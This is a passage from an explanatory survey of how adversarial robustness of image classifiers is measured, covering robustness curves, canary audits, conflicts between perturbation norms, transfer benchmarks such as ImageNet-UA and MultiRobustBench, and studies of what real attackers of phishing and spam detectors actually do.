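Removing ε from the ranking has two drawbacks, however. The area under a curve includes every budget up to the point where the imaginary network fails on its last image. Some of these budgets may allow changes large enough to alter what the picture shows, yet they count as much as the small ones. The score also depends on which networks are compared, so Scionis and colleagues keep a fixed reference set. The curves themselves avoid both problems, and a reader can look up the result at the budget that matters for a particular use.

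They suggest that curves can also save computation. If a new network's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established network's curve after 12,000, they would reject the new network at that point, because more passes can only lower its curve. This is a sensible rule for choosing between candidates, but it doesn't prove which network is more robust, because both curves are upper bounds and a better attack might lower the established network's curve below the new one's.

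### Audits that look for the weakest cases

Curves still average over ordinary test images. The audit by Jung and Szyller, which plants the mislabelled training images described earlier, looks for the places where a training method gives the least protection. To choose these images, which they call canaries, they calculate

score = m(x) − ε · ‖∇ₓm(x)‖₁

where m is the margin between the correct class and the strongest wrong class, and the second term estimates how far an ℓ∞ attack could lower it. For the three-input classifier, this is the expression 0.9 − 4.5ε from earlier. The images with the lowest scores become canaries, each labelled with its strongest wrong class.

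The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 with 1% canaries. MART and TRADES are variants of adversarial training.

| Training method | Success of an ordinary attack | Canaries that the network learned | Learned canaries restored by a small change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
| MART | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% |

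The three methods perform similarly under the ordinary attack, but TRADES differs from the other two under the audit. Many failures also occur well within the budget. With Mądry and colleagues' method, a change of 4/255 was enough to restore 61.13% of the learned canaries.

The last column counts only canaries that the network learned, and TRADES learned nearly all of them. A network that learns a wrong label firmly may place the image further from the decision boundary, which makes the label harder to reverse. In a follow-up experiment consistent with this explanation, Jung and Szyller moved the TRADES canaries closer to the boundary and retrained the network twice. The share restored rose to 73.81%, while the share learned fell. It would therefore be premature to conclude that TRADES is more robust in its weakest cases.

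The audit also requires training a new network on data that includes the canaries, so it can test a training method but not a finished network from a leaderboard. Adding the canaries changed accuracy under the standard attack by about two percentage points or less in these tests, so the audited networks were probably similar to the originals.

Jung and Szyller applied the same audit to two certified defences and found no change within a canary's certified distance that restored its label, so the audit was consistent with the certificates. With randomised smoothing, the average certified ℓ2 distance was 0.061 for canaries and 0.449 for ordinary images. This gap existed before the audit, but a single accuracy figure would not show it.

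## Untested perturbations and the behaviour of real attackers

FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and the suites built from them all search for changes that are small in some norm. An attacker could also rotate a picture, cover part of it or blur a logo. Researchers have measured how far robustness to one kind of change carries over to others, and a few records from deployed systems give some idea of which changes attackers make.

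### Why ℓ∞ attacks cannot reveal an ℓ1 weakness

A classifier with two inputs might change its answer when the first input rises by 0.3 and ignore the second. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 can move each input by up to 0.25, so the allowed changes form a square around the original point. The decision boundary lies outside the square, so the classifier is robust to this attacker. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 0.4 can split it between the two inputs, so the allowed changes form a diamond whose tips reach 0.4 along each axis. One tip crosses the boundary, and because that change alters only one input, an ℓ0 attacker could make it too.

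Every ℓ∞ attack searches inside the square, which contains no errors, so adding more ℓ∞ attacks to the suite, or even a perfect one, would reveal nothing. The diamond does not contain the whole square. At a corner of the square, both inputs have moved by 0.25, and the total of 0.5 exceeds the ℓ1 budget.

The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ regions differ much more for a real picture. The ℓ1 budget that Scionis and colleagues use for CIFAR-10 is 12, which lets an attacker change twelve of the 3,072 values across their whole range. Each change is about 32 times the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Even a proof of robustness at 8/255 in ℓ∞ guarantees robustness in ℓ1 only up to 8/255, or about 0.3% of the ℓ1 budget.

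### Conflicts between norms

For some tasks, no classifier can be robust in both norms. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* for a simple task with two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature usually equals the class. The many weak features are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and an average slightly above zero for class +1 and slightly below zero for class −1. If there are 10,000 weak features with averages of ±0.02, their sum averages ±200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class about 98% of the time.

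An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from −1 to +1 but can change the sum of the weak features by at most 2. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.04 can barely change the strong feature but can lower every weak feature by 0.04, which moves their average sum from +200 to −200.

Using both kinds of feature does not help. If the ℓ∞ attacker alters an example of class +1, the strong feature still indicates +1 while the weak ones look like those of class −1. If the ℓ1 attacker flips the strong feature of an example of class −1, the result looks exactly the same. Any answer the classifier gives is wrong in one of the two cases, so its average error against the two attackers is at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

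Tramèr and Boneh point out that real data are less simple, so they also measured the conflict on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 7.8 in ℓ1. Against attacks in the norm it was trained on, the ℓ∞ network scored 71.0% and the ℓ1 network 66.2%. When the attacker could choose either norm for each image, their accuracy fell to 16.4% and 53.1% respectively. A third network, trained on whichever attack was stronger for each image, reached 61.1%. Without any conflict, one network could have reached 66.2%, so the conflict lowers accuracy by about five points. Most of the ℓ∞ network's weakness comes from never having trained on ℓ1 changes.

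In their handwritten-digit experiments, a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks had an accuracy of 91.4% in that norm but only 6.8% when the attacker could choose between ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2. PGD in ℓ1 and ℓ2 missed much of this weakness. The network had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold of about the ℓ∞ budget. Most pixels in these images are black, and an ℓ∞ attacker cannot raise them past the threshold. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can, but PGD struggles to find these changes because the gradient is zero until a pixel passes the threshold. Attacks that need no gradients succeeded, so an evaluator who extends an ℓ∞ test to other norms should include some of them.

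Attackers can also combine different kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against both ℓ∞ changes and small rotations and shifts. Its accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to pick one kind for each image, and 56.0% when the attacker could combine them, for example by using half of each budget. On handwritten digits, allowing combinations lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%.

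### Training on one kind of change and testing on others

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 100 classes of ImageNet. They trained each network against one kind of attack and tested it on five: ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes, changes to the image's JPEG encoding, and elastic warping, which distorts the image smoothly by moving its pixels. They used six or seven sizes of each kind, for a total of 32 attacks.

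Training against strong warping raised accuracy under strong warping but lowered it under all the other attacks. Training against ℓ2 attacks gave slightly lower accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks than training against ℓ∞ attacks did, but higher accuracy under everything else. There is no natural way to convert an amount of warping into an ℓ∞ budget, so Kang and colleagues drew only conclusions that do not depend on doing so.

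Later that year, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, turned the idea into a benchmark called ImageNet-UA. It uses six attacks that designers are asked not to train on: ℓ1, warping, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise (a striped texture). The attacker uses gradients to choose the pattern of the fog or the direction and brightness of the snowflakes. The optimised snow was fainter than heavy random snow but caused more errors. The score for each attack is

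score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at six sizes) / (sum of the best accuracies reached by training against that attack)

A score of 100 therefore means that the network does as well as if it had trained on the attack. The table gives some of the results, with the average over the six attacks in the last column:

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Average score on the six attacks |
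|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Some of the robustness carries over to other attacks. Training at 4/255 in ℓ∞ triples the average score on them, and Dong and colleagues also report that adversarially trained networks resist some attacks they were not trained against. But the ℓ∞ score is a poor guide to how strong the training should be. Increasing the training perturbation from 4/255 to 16/255 raises the ℓ∞ score by 17 points but lowers the average on the other attacks by almost five. The loss of clean accuracy probably explains part of that fall.

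Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together took twice the computation of ℓ2 training but raised the best average score only from 50.7 to 50.9. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, raised an undefended network's average from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering clean accuracy. Adversarial training achieves a much higher average but usually lowers clean accuracy.

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, ran a larger test on 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks, using nine kinds of change, including colour shifts and two types of warping, at 20 strengths each. Their score also divides a network's accuracy under each attack by that of a network trained on that attack. The best average score over the 180 attacks was 67.76, but the best worst-case score was only 3.30. So for every network, at least one attack reduced accuracy to 3.3% or less, well below the 10%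 expected from guessing.

The worst-case score depends on a single attack at a single strength, so it may be too harsh if nobody would use that attack. The average is too generous because, as Carlini argued in criticising DEEPSEC, real attackers don't pick their attacks at random. Warping was the hardest kind of change to resist. The best score on elastic warping was 38.48, and longer training made the worst case under this attack worse even as the average over all attacks improved.

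A network trained on three norms had the highest average. A network trained only in ℓ2, with a million extra synthetic images, was close behind at 65.44. More training data can apparently make up for much of the lack of variety in training attacks.

The gap between norms persists in the much stronger networks that Scionis and colleagues ranked in 2026. The table gives the accuracy (%) of six CIFAR-10 networks under AutoAttack, on 1,000 images each:

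| Trained against | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (joint highest ℓ∞ accuracy in the set) | 67.8 | 70.9 | 10.3 |
| ℓ∞ (ResNet-18) | 57.6 | 65.7 | 5.3 |
| ℓ2 (ResNet-18) | 44.1 | 77.1 | 43.1 |
| ℓ1 | 35.5 | 62.2 | 52.0 |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | 35.5 | 58.9 | 41.3 |
| ℓ0 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 0.2 |

The two ResNet-18 networks have the same design and come from the same research group. Training in ℓ2 instead of ℓ∞ lowers ℓ∞ accuracy by 13.5 points and raises ℓ1 accuracy by almost 38 points, which agrees with the ImageNet results from 2019. This is probably because an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 also permits a large change to one or two values, so ℓ2 training includes some changes of this kind. The last network ranks first of the 20 in ℓ0 but has almost no robustness in the other three norms.

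### What attackers of deployed classifiers do

All these experiments assume an attacker who optimises the change. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) investigated whether real attackers do this, first by searching the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. Of the more than 1,600 reports it contained in August 2022, a search for "evasion" returned two and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. Apruzzese said in a later talk that the search had found no evidence of incidents caused by adversarial examples or gradient computations.

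They then examined the logs of a commercial detector that uses image classifiers to recognise phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples. Some pages used more than one tactic, and the most common were altering the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23), cropping (20) and leaving out the company's name (16). Most of these tricks stop software from reading the text in an image, and phishers have used similar ones for decades.

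Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that these attackers are unlikely to have computed gradients, but add that they cannot be certain, since only the attacker knows how a page was made.

A 2021 contest gives some evidence on repeated queries. Contestants had to alter the code of ten phishing pages so that each still looked the same but evaded seven detectors. The detectors returned a probability of phishing, and anything below 0.1 counted as an evasion. Four teams evaded every detector with every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries in total. The winning team had planned to copy the detectors, which takes many queries, but dropped the idea when it saw how few the leaders were using. It relied on expert knowledge of web pages instead. Its 320 queries come to 32 per page, whereas Square Attack in AutoAttack tries up to 5,000 changes per image.

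However, fewer queries did not mean less work. The winners were two people who submitted their last entry on day 42, while the team with 608 queries was one person who finished on day 12. The winners spent part of that time waiting to see how others did, so the dates overstate the difference in effort. The contest shows what skilled people can do when they can see a detector's scores, but not how often criminals get such access.

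Many deployed systems reveal little to attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers that Facebook uses against spam. The first blocks automated activity, the second checks for fake or stolen accounts, the third checks for unusual behaviour, and only the fourth classifies the content. Blocked spammers usually cannot tell which layer blocked them, and the same post may get different responses at different times. An attack that needs thousands of quick queries would probably fail at the first layer, even if the content classifier were not robust at all.

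An attacker may also succeed without fooling the classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an attack on the step that resizes an image before classification. The resized image shows something different from the original, and the classifier labels the resized image correctly.

### The case for and against norm-bounded tests

On one reading of this evidence, norm-bounded tests measure robustness to changes that attackers rarely make. Cropping a screenshot or deleting a logo changes many pixels by far more than 8/255, so a detector's score at that budget is weak evidence of how it handles such edits. Pixel norms don't apply to web-page code at all. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature, rather than computing the adversarial example.

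*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies this argument to systems that detect intruders in network traffic. Outsiders cannot see such a system's gradients and usually cannot query it. The traffic measurements it uses also depend heavily on one another, so an attacker often cannot change one without changing others. According to the paper, the most practical attacks are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model.

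One argument for norm-bounded tests is that they check a necessary condition for broader robustness. Suppose an attacker may make any change that preserves a picture's meaning. These changes include faint ones of up to 8/255, so robust accuracy against this attacker cannot be higher than robust accuracy in ℓ∞ at 8/255. A network that scores 0% in the ℓ∞ test therefore also scores 0% against the broader attacker, but a high score does not show that the network is robust to that attacker.

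On this view, gradients are just a fast way for the evaluator to find errors that an attacker might find another way. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes a similar point about its own gradient attack. An attacker without gradients could search by trial and error, as Square Attack does, but would probably need more attempts.

The necessary-condition argument holds only if the attacker can make the changes in the test. An attacker can change every pixel of an uploaded photograph, but not every measurement taken from network traffic. A low score is also less urgent if an attacker has no practical way to find the errors. Norm-bounded tests are therefore most relevant to systems that accept arbitrary images and use a public model, or a model similar enough to a public one for adversarial examples to transfer. Tests with fog, warping or colour shifts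 cover more of what such an attacker could do, but still only the changes that someone thought to include.

Incident records contain only attacks that somebody noticed. The phishing study started from pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, so it would have missed any gradient attack that made the detector confident a page was harmless. The researchers also selected pages by eye, and would probably have missed changes too faint to see. Even if the sample were representative and none of its 100 pages involved gradients, the true share of gradient attacks could still be as high as 3%.

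Public databases miss other cases. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) surveyed practitioners and estimated how many security incidents involving machine learning never reach the media. It concluded that such incidents happen but are less common than ordinary security problems.

A system operator's own logs are still the best guide to what to fix first, because they show which tricks are working now. They are less useful for predicting what attackers will do after the fix. In 2022, phishers had little reason to compute gradients because cropping and blurring still worked. AI agents that can write attacks on published defences have since reduced the expertise needed, so the low count from 2022 may not hold.
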